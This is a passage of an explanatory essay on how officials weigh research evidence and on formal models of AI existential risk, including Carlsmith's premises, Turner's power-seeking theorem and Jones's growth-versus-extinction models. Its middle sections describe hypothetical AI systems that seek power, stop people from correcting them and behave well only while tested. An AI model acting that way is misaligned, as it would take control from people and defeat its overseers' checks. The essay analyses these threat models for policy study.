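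Neither the story nor the plain argument significantly changed support for the policies. But legislators who had read the story rated themselves less likely to discuss the policies with colleagues, introduce them for debate or ask a staff member for a brief. They scored 0.36 points lower on this seven-point scale than legislators who had read nothing. They also agreed more with objections, such as the view that parents should take responsibility for the children they chose to have.

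The drop in willingness to act is only just statistically significant. If the story had no effect, a difference that large would turn up by chance about 4 times in 100. Winett and colleagues also compared three messages on several outcomes, so one or two results like this are not very surprising. The safer conclusion is that the story did not help. Republicans scored 1.7 points below Democrats on the same scale, a far larger difference than any message made.

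The same story that failed with legislators had increased support among the general public in a separate study that autumn. Legislators differ from the public in several ways that might explain this. Most of their legislatures had recently considered childcare, so they may have had a voting record to defend. They also have to think about budgets, and because they use stories to persuade people, they may be quicker to notice when someone uses one on them.

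*How Narrative Focus and a Statistical Map Shape Health Policy Support* (Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach, 2015) reports an earlier experiment, which surveyed 496 state legislators in the spring of 2012 about food deserts, poor areas without a supermarket nearby. One group read about Jason Footes, a real boy in Philadelphia who was trying to lose weight in a neighbourhood where healthy food was hard to find. Another read about Philadelphia children in general. Half the readers of each text also saw a national map of food deserts. Everyone who had read a text then listed up to three thoughts.

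Readers of Jason's story without the map wrote an average of 0.46 counterarguments each. One legislator wrote, "I doubt the location of a supermarket is going to fix Jason's problem." The average was 0.22 among those who also saw the map, about the same as among readers of the text on children in general, with or without the map. The map probably helped by showing that Jason's situation was common.

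However, no combination of text and map raised support for the policies significantly above that of legislators who had read nothing. The map seems only to have corrected a problem that the story about one boy had created.

These results are compatible with the email experiment, because a legislator may open a story to disagree with it. AI was also a new topic for many state legislatures in 2021, while legislators had been arguing about childcare and obesity for years. In addition, the two surveys relied on the 7 or 8 per cent of legislators who agreed to take part, whereas Schiff and Schiff could observe every office they emailed.

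### Whether rigour counts

Stories often fail to persuade, but good research might do better. Daniel Bergan and three colleagues describe a test of this in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* (2025). They recruited 232 elected local officials, including mayors, council members and school board members, and showed each either strong or weak evidence on two of four policies: cash assistance, rent control, "stand-your-ground" self-defence laws and focused deterrence, a strategy for reducing crime.

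All the evidence was real. Strong evidence came from several large studies, and weak evidence from a single small study or an anecdote. On cash assistance, for example, the strong message cited reviews of American programmes that found no sign that recipients worked less. The weak one cited a local news story about a small programme in Birmingham, Alabama.

Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence barely changed it. Conservative officials were more likely than others to find weak evidence on rent control convincing, but no more likely to find strong evidence convincing. They were harder to persuade on cash assistance, even when the evidence was strong.

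The officials Bergan studied became more favourable to rent control, while in Lee's experiment a sentence about expert opinion had made officials less favourable to it. Both groups may have reasoned sensibly from what they were shown, since a policy can have good and bad effects. Whoever picks the studies therefore has considerable power over officials' views.

A much larger experiment suggests that officials hardly care about rigour at all. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, surveyed 1,713 people in American local government in November 2025 for the People Lab, a research group at Harvard. The participants compared two invented programmes side by side, for instance two ways of reducing evictions, and chose which of them, if either, to recommend. Each did this four times. The programmes appeared in a table with 15 rows covering cost, results, method of evaluation,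 political support and so on. Because Spohn and colleagues varied every row at random, they could work out how much each one affected the choice:

| Difference between programmes | Increase in the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large effect rather than none | 28 |
| Favourable rather than unfavourable politics | 8.9 |
| Low rather than high cost | 5.7 |
| Fits existing processes rather than needing new ones | 5.4 |
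| Statistically significant result rather than an insignificant one | 4.2 |
| About 5,000 people in the evaluation rather than 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomised experiment rather than a focus group | 2.2 (could be chance) |

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who joins the programme, so later differences between those who joined and those who did not are probably due to the programme. A focus group is a guided discussion with people who took part in the programme. It can show what they liked but is a very poor way to measure evictions. Yet the study's participants valued a large effect as much when it came from a focus group as when it came from a randomised experiment. They also rated the evaluation itself as more trustworthy when the reported effect was large, though nothing else about it had changed. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect.

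The wording of a result also mattered more than the method behind it. In the housing version, the city's eviction rate was 6 per cent, and a programme with a large effect cut it by 1.5 percentage points. An evaluator can truthfully call this a reduction of 25 per cent, 1.5 percentage points, or half a standard deviation (a measure of how much the rate varies between cities). Presenting a large effect as a percentage change in the table made participants more than 10 points more likely to recommend the programme.

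A third experiment, with state government officials, supports Bergan's finding. In *Do you want a state government official to support your policy idea?*, Carter, Cheng and colleagues report that decision makers were 22 per cent more likely to support a sample programme if it was backed by rigorous research and labelled "evidence-based".

### Why the results differ

Differences between the samples may explain the results. All of Bergan's participants held elected office, but only 2.5 per cent of the People Lab's did (about 43 people). Most of the others were lower-level managers and front-line staff. Politicians might care more about being able to defend a decision with strong research. Spohn and colleagues found that supervisors and front-line workers answered in much the same way, but they had too few politicians to draw firm conclusions about them. Only 0.7 per cent of the people they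 emailed replied, so even their large sample may be unrepresentative.

The tasks also differed. In one, officials read a single message about one policy, and in the other, people compared two columns of 15 rows. The pilot studies found no systematic difference between tables with fewer than 10 rows and tables with more than 20. This counts against the otherwise plausible explanation that people comparing columns might look for the biggest result and ignore the rest, while officials reading one message have time to think about its source.

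The treatments probably explain more. The People Lab estimated the effect of each feature separately, whereas Bergan's strong and weak messages differed simultaneously in the number of studies, their size and often the kind of source. If the effects in the table add up, a programme with a randomised experiment, a large sample and a statistically significant result would gain 9.6 points over one with a focus group, a tiny sample and an insignificant result. That is a respectable effect, but only about a third of that of a large reported benefit.

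Real studies differ in their findings as well as their quality. If Bergan's strong messages described clearer benefits than the weak ones, some officials may have responded to the benefits and not to the quality of the research, as the People Lab's participants did. Carter and colleagues labelled their rigorous programme as rigorous, so officials may have responded to the label and not to the rigour itself.

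The most likely explanation is that officials respond when someone tells them evidence is strong, but seldom judge its strength themselves. This would fit all three results, although none of the experiments tested it directly. If so, a committee needs staff who can judge research before the members see it, which is much of what the Office of Technology Assessment did for Congress until 1995.

Researchers may be partly to blame for what officials overlook. Spohn and colleagues used a language model to check 15,995 research documents on public policy. About 88 per cent described the evaluation method, but only about 30 per cent mentioned costs and fewer than 12 per cent mentioned the political context. Both mattered more to participants than the evaluation method did.

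### How far one study should move a belief

An official who reads a study usually has some idea of the answer already, and has to decide how far to change it. There is a standard rule for this, which Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, used as a benchmark for real people:

new belief = old belief + k × (study's result − old belief)

k = variance of old belief / (variance of old belief + variance of study)

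The variance measures uncertainty, so it is small for a precise study or a confident person. The number k is the weight the official should give the study. It ranges from 0, where the official's estimate doesn't change, to 1, where the official adopts the study's result.

Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a variance of 4, and a study then finds an increase of 10 points. If the study's variance is 1, k is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and the official should now expect an increase of 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 8.4 points. If the study's variance is 16, k is 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2, and the official should expect only 3.6 points. The official's estimate should change four times as much after the more precise study, even though the reported increase is the same.

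Vivalt and Coville use the term "variance neglect" for paying too little attention to this difference. Someone with the bias might give the precise study a weight of 0.6 and the imprecise one a weight of 0.4, and end up at 6.8 and 5.2, having learned too little from the precise study and too much from the imprecise one. Small pilot projects often report large but uncertain benefits, so a government that neglects variance will tend to expand programmes that then disappoint.

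To test for the bias, Vivalt and Coville interviewed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only about a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers and aid organisation staff. Each person assigned probabilities to a programme's possible effects, saw results from two hypothetical studies, and then did so again. Some saw narrow confidence intervals, which mark the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Others saw wide intervals or none.

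On average, people adjusted less to the width of the intervals than the rule requires. This evidence is rather noisy, because the main comparison was statistically significant in only one of three versions. There was better evidence that people changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news. Vivalt and Coville estimate that, with both biases, a typical participant who read six studies of cash transfers would expect enrolment to rise by 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 under the rule, and would be too confident in that estimate.

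Policymakers initially expected more from the programmes than researchers did and were more certain of their expectations, despite knowing less about the research. But the researchers' biases were not significantly smaller, so hiring more researchers would not obviously solve the problem.

"Neglect" may also be too strong a word. In another part of the interview, 308 participants divided money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the choices of one randomly picked person would take effect. Those who saw wide confidence intervals for cash transfers gave 8.4 percentage points less of the money to the transfers and more to research. By Vivalt and Coville's rough calculation, they should have given the transfers 14.5 points less, so people noticed the uncertainty but underestimated it.

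Some officials may not understand confidence intervals. In a follow-up with members of the public, people offered an average of 22.4 tokens for a result with a 95 per cent interval 5.26 points wide, and 24.0 tokens for one with a 99 per cent interval 6.92 points wide. The two intervals describe the same precision, so the offers should have been equal. People's offers matched precision more closely when they saw sample sizes instead, which suggests that giving sample sizes would be an easy way to improve briefing papers.

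### Misreading an unwelcome table

The updating rule assumes that people read the study correctly. In November 2014, researchers emailed all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark to test whether politicians do, and 954 answered. Some saw a small table with the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at two schools and had to say which school did better. The councillors knew the figures were made up. The figures worked out to 84 per cent satisfaction at one school and 75 per cent at the other, so there was only one right answer.

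When the schools were called "A" and "B", about three-quarters of the councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. The researchers then gave other councillors the same numbers but called one school public and the other private, a contested subject in Danish local politics. They also ran a similar test on road maintenance. With the labels in place, 84 to 98 per cent of the councillors whose views the figures most strongly supported answered correctly, compared with 38 to 61 per cent of those whose views the figures most strongly contradicted.

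In a third test, more evidence did not overcome this. Councillors saw one, three or five sets of figures on how often a public and a private provider succeeded in rehabilitating patients, all favouring the same provider. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between its supporters and opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one set to 50 with five, mainly because councillors who liked the answer became better at finding it while the others hardly improved. The same pattern appeared when the public provider was better, but it could have been due to chance.

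The councillors' answers had no consequences, and some may have used the question to state which kind of school they preferred. A politician with a real contract to award might read more carefully. But ordinary Danes made similar mistakes about schools, so politicians' experience with figures did not seem to prevent such mistakes.

The Danish result need not conflict with Bergan's finding that ideology made little difference for two of his four policies. His officials read prose that stated a conclusion, whereas the Danish councillors had to work out the conclusion from raw numbers, which gave them more opportunity to make mistakes that favoured their own views. The Danish result is a problem for the idea that a formal model settles arguments because anyone can inspect it, since people can inspect the same numbers and still disagree about what they are.

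### Letters to Brazilian taxpayers

The experiments above measured clicks, opinions, sums and hypothetical choices. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) also measured what governments did. The researchers ran two experiments with an association of Brazilian municipalities, and 2,150 municipalities took part in one or both. Brazilian mayors are directly elected and can decide many local policies by themselves, so changing one mayor's beliefs can change policy.

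In the first experiment, which was about beliefs, 764 local officials, mostly mayors, bid for the results of studies on programmes for young children. They bid with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, offering the equivalent of about $36 on average. They bid more for large studies than for small ones and gave them more weight afterwards, though sample size probably influenced them less than the updating rule would require. They made no distinction between studies from rich countries and poor ones. About a quarter did not change their beliefs at all.

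Hjort and colleagues ran their second experiment at a 2016 convention in Brasília that 1,818 mayors attended. They invited a random half to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers, which covered the letters' content and how much they had increased payments in earlier studies. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their towns sent such letters. In the control group, 32 per cent of towns did, and attending the session raised that share by 10 percentage points.

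Mayors who choose to attend a talk on taxes may already care more about taxes, so the fair comparison is between all the mayors who were invited and all those who were not. If the session affected only the 38 per cent who came, and raised adoption among them by 10 percentage points, then the invitation raised adoption by about 4 points among all those invited, which is impressive for an email and a short talk.

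This is good evidence that giving politicians information can change policy, but less clear evidence that the research was what changed it. Some mayors may not have known about the letters, and a trusted official might have had the same effect by recommending them without mentioning a study. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge this, but they argue that the session did more than remind mayors to collect taxes, because it had no effect on whether towns offered financial incentives for paying.

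The letters were also unusually easy to adopt. They are cheap, few people object to them, and a mayor who dislikes the results can stop sending them. No party had a position on them and no industry opposed them, so a mayor who believed the letters worked had little reason not to send them. The childcare policies in Winett's survey, by contrast, would have needed large budgets and a majority in the legislature.

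### A decision that happens once

None of these experiments tested a one-off national decision about a harm that has never occurred. Most of the officials worked for cities or states, and other places had already tried most of the policies. Randomised experiments need many similar units, such as 7,300 offices or 1,818 towns, so that researchers can compare those that received a treatment with those that did not, but a country deciding whether to restrict a new technology is a single unit.

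The People Lab's result is especially hard to apply to AI risk legislation. Its participants cared most about how well a programme had worked, but a law against an unprecedented catastrophe has no results to report, and even its success would not be visible. Legislators would have to rely on something else, perhaps the cost, the politics or the reputation of the person giving the warning. This is a guess based on the order of the remaining rows in the table and on what legislators say about witnesses, and no experiment has confirmed it.

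The updating rule is also much less useful for estimates of extinction risk, because nobody knows the right variance to use. For a study of school enrolment, researchers can get a reasonable figure from the data. Suppose a senator puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2 per cent, with a variance of 4, and an expert says 10 per cent. If the variance of the expert's estimate is 1, the senator should move to 8.4 per cent. If it is 400, the senator should move only to about 2.1 per cent. Since the right figure is unknown, a senator who moves a long way and one who hardly moves can both claim to be following the rule.

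Niskanen Center's *policymakers follow informed expertise* features Adam Zelizer, who prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met with about 75 legislators in an unnamed Southern state. He gave each legislator four of the briefings, chosen at random, to see how the information changed their positions. Researchers could get somewhat closer to the case of AI legislation by doing the same in Congress with AI bills and recording who sponsors them. That would test how a briefing affects individual members, but not how it affects the law, because the law also depends on party leaders, companies and the president, and there is no second Congress without briefings to compare against.

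## Attempts to model AI risk, 2021–2026

Legislators cannot run an experiment to learn how to respond to a warning about something that has never happened, so they have to judge the argument itself. The argument that AI threatens humanity has more steps than its critics sometimes suggest, and several people have tried to express parts of it mathematically.

### The argument in six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, set out the argument in numbered steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered what might happen by 2070, and each premise takes the earlier ones as given:

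1. Companies will be able to build and afford AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems will make plans, and will understand how gaining power over people would help them.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do seek it but still look attractive to use.
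4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Premise 4 can hold even if the machine does not hate people, because money, computers and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. A system that plans well and has the wrong goal therefore has a reason to acquire them and to stop anyone from correcting it. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but does not try to avoid cleanup.

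Carlsmith's argument ends with people losing power, not necessarily dying, so anyone who says that AI will kill everyone is claiming more than he did. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats extinction as a separate claim that needs its own explanation, because people live all over the world in very different conditions and some might survive even an enormous disaster.

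Researchers can look for evidence on some of these steps without waiting until 2070. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the premises as smaller claims. One is that some systems will be aware of whether they are in training or in real use. This matters because such a system might behave well only while people are testing it.

### Multiplying the premises

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the six numbers:

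| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Main reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful planning systems are possible | 65% | 65% | AI may progress more slowly |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Specialised systems that do not plan may do the work |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% | Good training and testing may be enough |
| 4. They do $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Smaller failures may prompt people to fix the problem |
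| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5.4% | People may still regain control |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The systems might create a good future anyway |

Every input is Carlsmith's own judgement, as he acknowledged. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. Small increases in the first five probabilities, to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent, are enough to double the result to about 10 per cent, and few people could explain why a premise should get 40 per cent rather than 46.

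Long chains of premises also tend to produce low numbers, because people hesitate to put any step close to 100 per cent and each extra step lowers the product. People also find it hard to judge a later premise as if they had already learned that the earlier ones were true. If AI systems have done $1 trillion of damage despite everyone's precautions, those precautions must be worse than people hoped, which makes premise 5 more likely than it seems today. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true. In the other direction, Carlsmith admitted that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were already worried about it, and that predictions this specific are usually wrong.

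Like the Drake-style equation for AI doom, the chain at least helps people who disagree see which step to discuss. Someone who now treats premise 1 as certain and accepts the other estimates gets 7.9 per cent. Someone who thinks developers will solve the problem in premise 3 almost every time, and so lowers its probability from 40 to 4 per cent, gets 0.5 per cent. These two people disagree mainly about premise 3, so they should discuss testing rather than extinction.

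### A theorem and a map

The idea that most goals give a system a reason to seek power is the part of the argument closest to being proved. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of it in a 2021 paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For example, suppose an agent must choose between shutting down, which leads to one outcome, and staying on, which lets it choose among nine others. If its goal is random, so that each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it will prefer to stay on nine times out of ten.

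However, the theorem is about agents that choose perfectly and goals picked at random. Companies train imperfect systems towards goals that people want, which can include accepting a shutdown. So the proof gives a reason to worry about premise 4, but no probability for any real system.

David Manheim, Aryeh Englander and colleagues introduced the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project in 2021 and published a summary report the next year. They set out to map the whole argument about AI risk, including questions that specialists dispute, such as how people might build human-level AI, how abruptly it might improve, and whether training gives a system the goals its developers intended. They linked each question to the ones that depend on its answer, using software that can take probabilities for the early questions and calculate what they imply for the later ones.

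A map of this kind has an advantage over a chain because one answer can affect several steps. If AI improves abruptly, people have less time to find faults before they start using a system and less time to regain control afterwards, so premises 4 and 5 both become more likely. Someone who multiplies six probabilities has to allow for this when choosing each one. But MTAIR provides a structure without an estimate of the risk. Someone still has to supply the probabilities, and there are many more of them than Carlsmith's six.

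### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, took the danger as given and asked how much of it people should accept. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10 per cent a year, but with a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. The longer people use it, the richer they become if they survive. He showed that they should stop when:

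value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

By the usual American figures, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the equation implies that people should continue until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. One common assumption is that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. In that case, the left-hand side rises by the natural logarithm of the growth in consumption. It has to rise by 4, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10 per cent a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent. The other rows of the table assume that extra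 consumption loses its value faster:

| Value of extra consumption falls | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the right-hand side is 5, which is below today's value of 6, so people should stop using AI at once under all three assumptions. Doubling the risk from 1 per cent can therefore cut the recommended period of AI use from 40 years to zero. Jones wrote that his two risk figures were "completely made up", so the model cannot show whether to proceed.

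Chad Jones's model of economic growth and existential risk from AI gives very different answers for yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent, and its answers depend heavily on how much people value becoming very rich. Few people would have guessed either result. The model also shows why people who agree on the size of the risk might disagree about taking it. Extra consumption is worth more to the poor, so they have more reason to gamble. If AI also cures diseases, much larger risks become acceptable, because the gamble then saves lives as well as endangering them. These results make it unfair to say, as a commenter on the forum LessWrong did under *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, that the mathematics only formalised a vague point that words could have made just as well.

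*The AI Dilemma* (2024) meets part of Cowen's demand because it appeared in a refereed journal, the *American Economic Review: Insights*. It does not give him the model he wanted, one that derives a high risk, because Jones assumed a high risk from the start.

### What a 1 per cent risk is worth

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, assumed that people will develop AI anyway and asked what they should pay to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. To avoid a 1 per cent risk of death, a person should therefore be willing to pay:

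1% × $10 million = $100,000

This is more than a year of American output per person, which is around $86,000 (Stanford GSB, 2026). If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, this amount could justify spending 5 to 10 per cent of income every year. The calculation counts only people alive now, so it does not depend on concern for future generations, which advocates of work on existential risk often appeal to.

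But $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the risk entirely, and spending might not do that. So Jones added an equation for what the money achieves:

remaining risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, x is the amount spent and α is how effective the spending is. In his main case, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. On these assumptions, the best share of output to spend is 15.8 per cent every year for the decade. If the risk is 0.5 per cent, the best share is 8.3 per cent. When he varied all the uncertain assumptions at random, the best share averaged above 8 per cent, although it was zero in some cases where the risk was low and the spending ineffective.

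For the United States, 15.8 per cent of output is roughly $4.6 trillion a year. Nobody knows how to spend that much on making AI safe, or whether it would remove half of the removable risk or almost none. Jones compared his result with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of output when faced with a death rate of about 0.3 per cent. The comparison supports the value he puts on life, but not his assumptions about what the money would achieve, because nobody knows as much about reducing the risk from an AI system that doesn't exist yet as people knew about slowing a virus by staying at home.

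### Models of AI that speeds up AI research

Economists have better data on whether AI will start to improve itself faster and faster. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) shows that it might not follow even if machines did all the research, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last, or researchers could run short of computers for their experiments.

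They worked out when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. The condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

return to research × response of research to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

For the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues divided the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year, which gives 1. For the last number they used 6.5, based on how computing power used in training raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI models. The middle number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

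One estimate of how close the industry is to the threshold, a 15 per cent productivity gain per point, uses a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive. Claude's score had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing. Each point was therefore worth about 9 per cent (1.09¹⁶ is about 4), which is below the threshold. The engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive to reach it.

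Cunningham and colleagues point out that the engineers' estimate is probably too high. It also concerned a different version of Claude from the one whose score they used. But the threshold may be too high as well. To calculate it, they used a 2024 study's estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, though they also cite a 2026 estimate that it grows tenfold. If research inputs still triple each year, the 2026 estimate raises the return to research from 1 to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so the condition is met. Cowen was asking for arguments that people could inspect in this way.

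*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder. In that model, AI development can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. This can also happen across an industry whose companies share improvements, even if it could not happen within any one of them.

These models cover AI progress but not catastrophe. Progress might accelerate only on tasks where success is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, and have little effect on the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues discuss misaligned AI in a few sentences, warning that sudden gains would leave less time to put safeguards in place. Carlsmith makes the same point about premise 5, so a good forecast of acceleration would help estimate one of his six probabilities, but not whether the systems would seek power.

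### The case against the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasters have neither past cases to count nor a theory to calculate from, and this objection applies to Carlsmith's six probabilities too. Their paper *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* discusses researchers who estimated the computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a brain. Even if that assumption is right, it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the AI.

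Weather forecasters and the best forecasters of elections and wars earn trust through their records. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record of ordinary forecasts shows almost nothing about skill with very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 per cent, even if the true figure is one in a million. They calculate that, under the usual logarithmic scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be fairly sure which is better.

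The number of forecasts needed is so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events. If both predicted the same events, about 100,000 forecasts should be enough, by a rough calculation. That is still more than anyone will make, so the objection holds.

Bringing the forecasters together does not help much either. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. Afterwards, the experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, with the middle half of their estimates between 0.25 and 12 per cent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent, and three-quarters of them gave estimates of 1 per cent or less.

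Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The scoring rule also encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who gives a rare event no chance receives an infinite penalty if it happens, while one who exaggerates the chance loses very little. Their suspicion is plausible for the AI experts but fits the superforecasters less well, since they have the most experience with such scoring rules and gave the lowest numbers.

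Scott Alexander had discussed the lack of past cases a year earlier in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, his reply to Cowen. He describes what he calls "reference class tennis". One player says that people have made a hundred major inventions since they began farming and none of them killed everyone, so the risk is about zero. The other says that more intelligent human species have replaced less intelligent ones about a dozen times, so the risk is about 100 per cent. Alexander agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that counting cases will not settle the matter, but contrary to them he concludes that everyone has to make a best guess anyway, and his own was 33 per cent.

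He also proposes that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50 per cent chance. That rule fails when there are more than two possibilities. A person who knows nothing about AI would have to give 50 per cent each to extinction, survival without power, and a good outcome, which adds up to 150 per cent.

Other defenders of forecasting point out that a critic who calls the risk "negligible" has also estimated a probability, but nobody can tell whether it is one in a hundred or one in a million. They also value seeing how estimates change over time. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 and at 70 per cent by 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion, when several commentators were still arguing that it would not happen.

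Extinction forecasts cannot be tested this way, but forecasters can also give probabilities for events that would come before extinction. Suppose a sceptic gives a 1 per cent chance that AI will help attackers shut down a national power grid in the next five years, and a worried colleague gives 80 per cent. Within five years, one of them will look like a much better guide to how AI is developing. This would not prove either of them right about extinction, but it would help a government more than comparing their estimates of extinction risk.

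### How asteroids differ

Asteroids show what a better-founded estimate of an unprecedented disaster looks like. Nobody has ever recorded an impact large enough to threaten civilisation. But astronomers can count asteroids of different sizes, work out how often they cross the Earth's path, and compare the results with craters and with the thousands of small impacts they have observed. The energy of an impact depends on the asteroid's mass and speed. The risk to one person is then:

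risk of death per year = chance of an impact per year × share of humanity it would kill

In 1994 the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison estimated that an impact large enough to ruin harvests around the world would happen about once in 500,000 years and kill perhaps a quarter of all people. A person's yearly risk of dying this way was therefore 1/500,000 × 1/4, or one in 2 million, and the risk over a 75-year life was about one in 27,000. With 5.6 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths was 2,800 a year, although the actual number is zero in nearly every year.

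About 130 of those expected deaths would be American. At $10 million a life, avoiding them would be worth $1.3 billion a year, while a telescope survey cost a few million. A survey can show that most asteroids will miss Earth, and it would probably give decades of warning about one that will hit, although it cannot stop it.

Congress took up the asteroid threat in the 1990s, and by 1998 NASA had the goal of finding 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years. It reached that goal by about 2011. In 2005 Congress passed a law telling NASA to find 90 per cent of those larger than 140 metres by the end of 2020. The 140-metre threshold came from a 2003 NASA study that compared the cost of searching for smaller asteroids with the damage they could do, so formal analysis helped set the terms of the law, as it had with the ozone treaty.

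The calculation was only one reason for the attention. In July 1994 people around the world watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth, and in 1998 two films about impacts filled cinemas. The calculation also did not guarantee funding. Congress was slow to pay for the space telescope needed to meet the 2005 target, and by the deadline astronomers had found fewer than half of the asteroids.

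### Which probability would change the decision

A government that cannot settle the probability of an AI catastrophe can still use break-even analysis, as agencies do for security rules. If AI killed every American, the loss would be 340 million × $10 million, or $3,400 trillion. Suppose that a measure would reduce the chance of this by one hundredth:

| Measure | Cost per year | Yearly risk at which it breaks even |
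|---|---|---|
| Inspections and incident reports | $100 million | 1 in 340,000 |
| A programme costing 5% of output | $1.5 trillion | About 4% |

Almost everyone in the 2022 tournament would presumably put the yearly risk above one in 340,000, since even the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent by 2100 is about one in 20,000 a year. Their disagreement therefore doesn't affect whether the cheap measure is worth its cost. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is 4 per cent every year, so the expensive programme wouldn't be worth its cost unless it reduced the risk by much more than a hundredth.

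Between these extremes, the result depends heavily on the probability. In Jones's main case, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk over ten years exceeds about 0.24 per cent. The experts' median of 3 per cent, spread evenly over the rest of the century, comes to about 0.4 per cent a decade, which would justify spending more than 5 per cent of output a year. The superforecasters' median comes to 0.05 per cent a decade, which would justify no spending. The two groups, using the same model, would therefore disagree about more than a trillion dollars a year, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that neither could show the other that it was wrong.

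Their objection is weaker for cheap measures, which governments can defend without settling on a number. But as with terrorism, the result depends on how much the measure is assumed to reduce the risk, and with a loss of $3,400 trillion, almost any invented figure for that reduction would justify the measure. An inspection that finds dangerous behaviour in time is worth having even if the risk of extinction is zero, because the same behaviour can cause ordinary disasters.

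### Whether Cowen was right

Cowen said in 2023 that he had found no mathematical model of how AI would end the world. By then, Carlsmith's calculation had been public for two years, and Turner's theorem and MTAIR's map were also available. Cowen was wrong if he meant that nobody had written down assumptions for others to dispute.

He was right on his main point, that AI risk had no model comparable to those of Covid-19 and the climate. The Imperial College team could estimate the virus's fatality rate from early cases, and other scientists could soon check that estimate against new ones. Nobody could check Carlsmith's 40 per cent against anything. No refereed paper in a leading science journal had derived a high risk of catastrophe from evidence.

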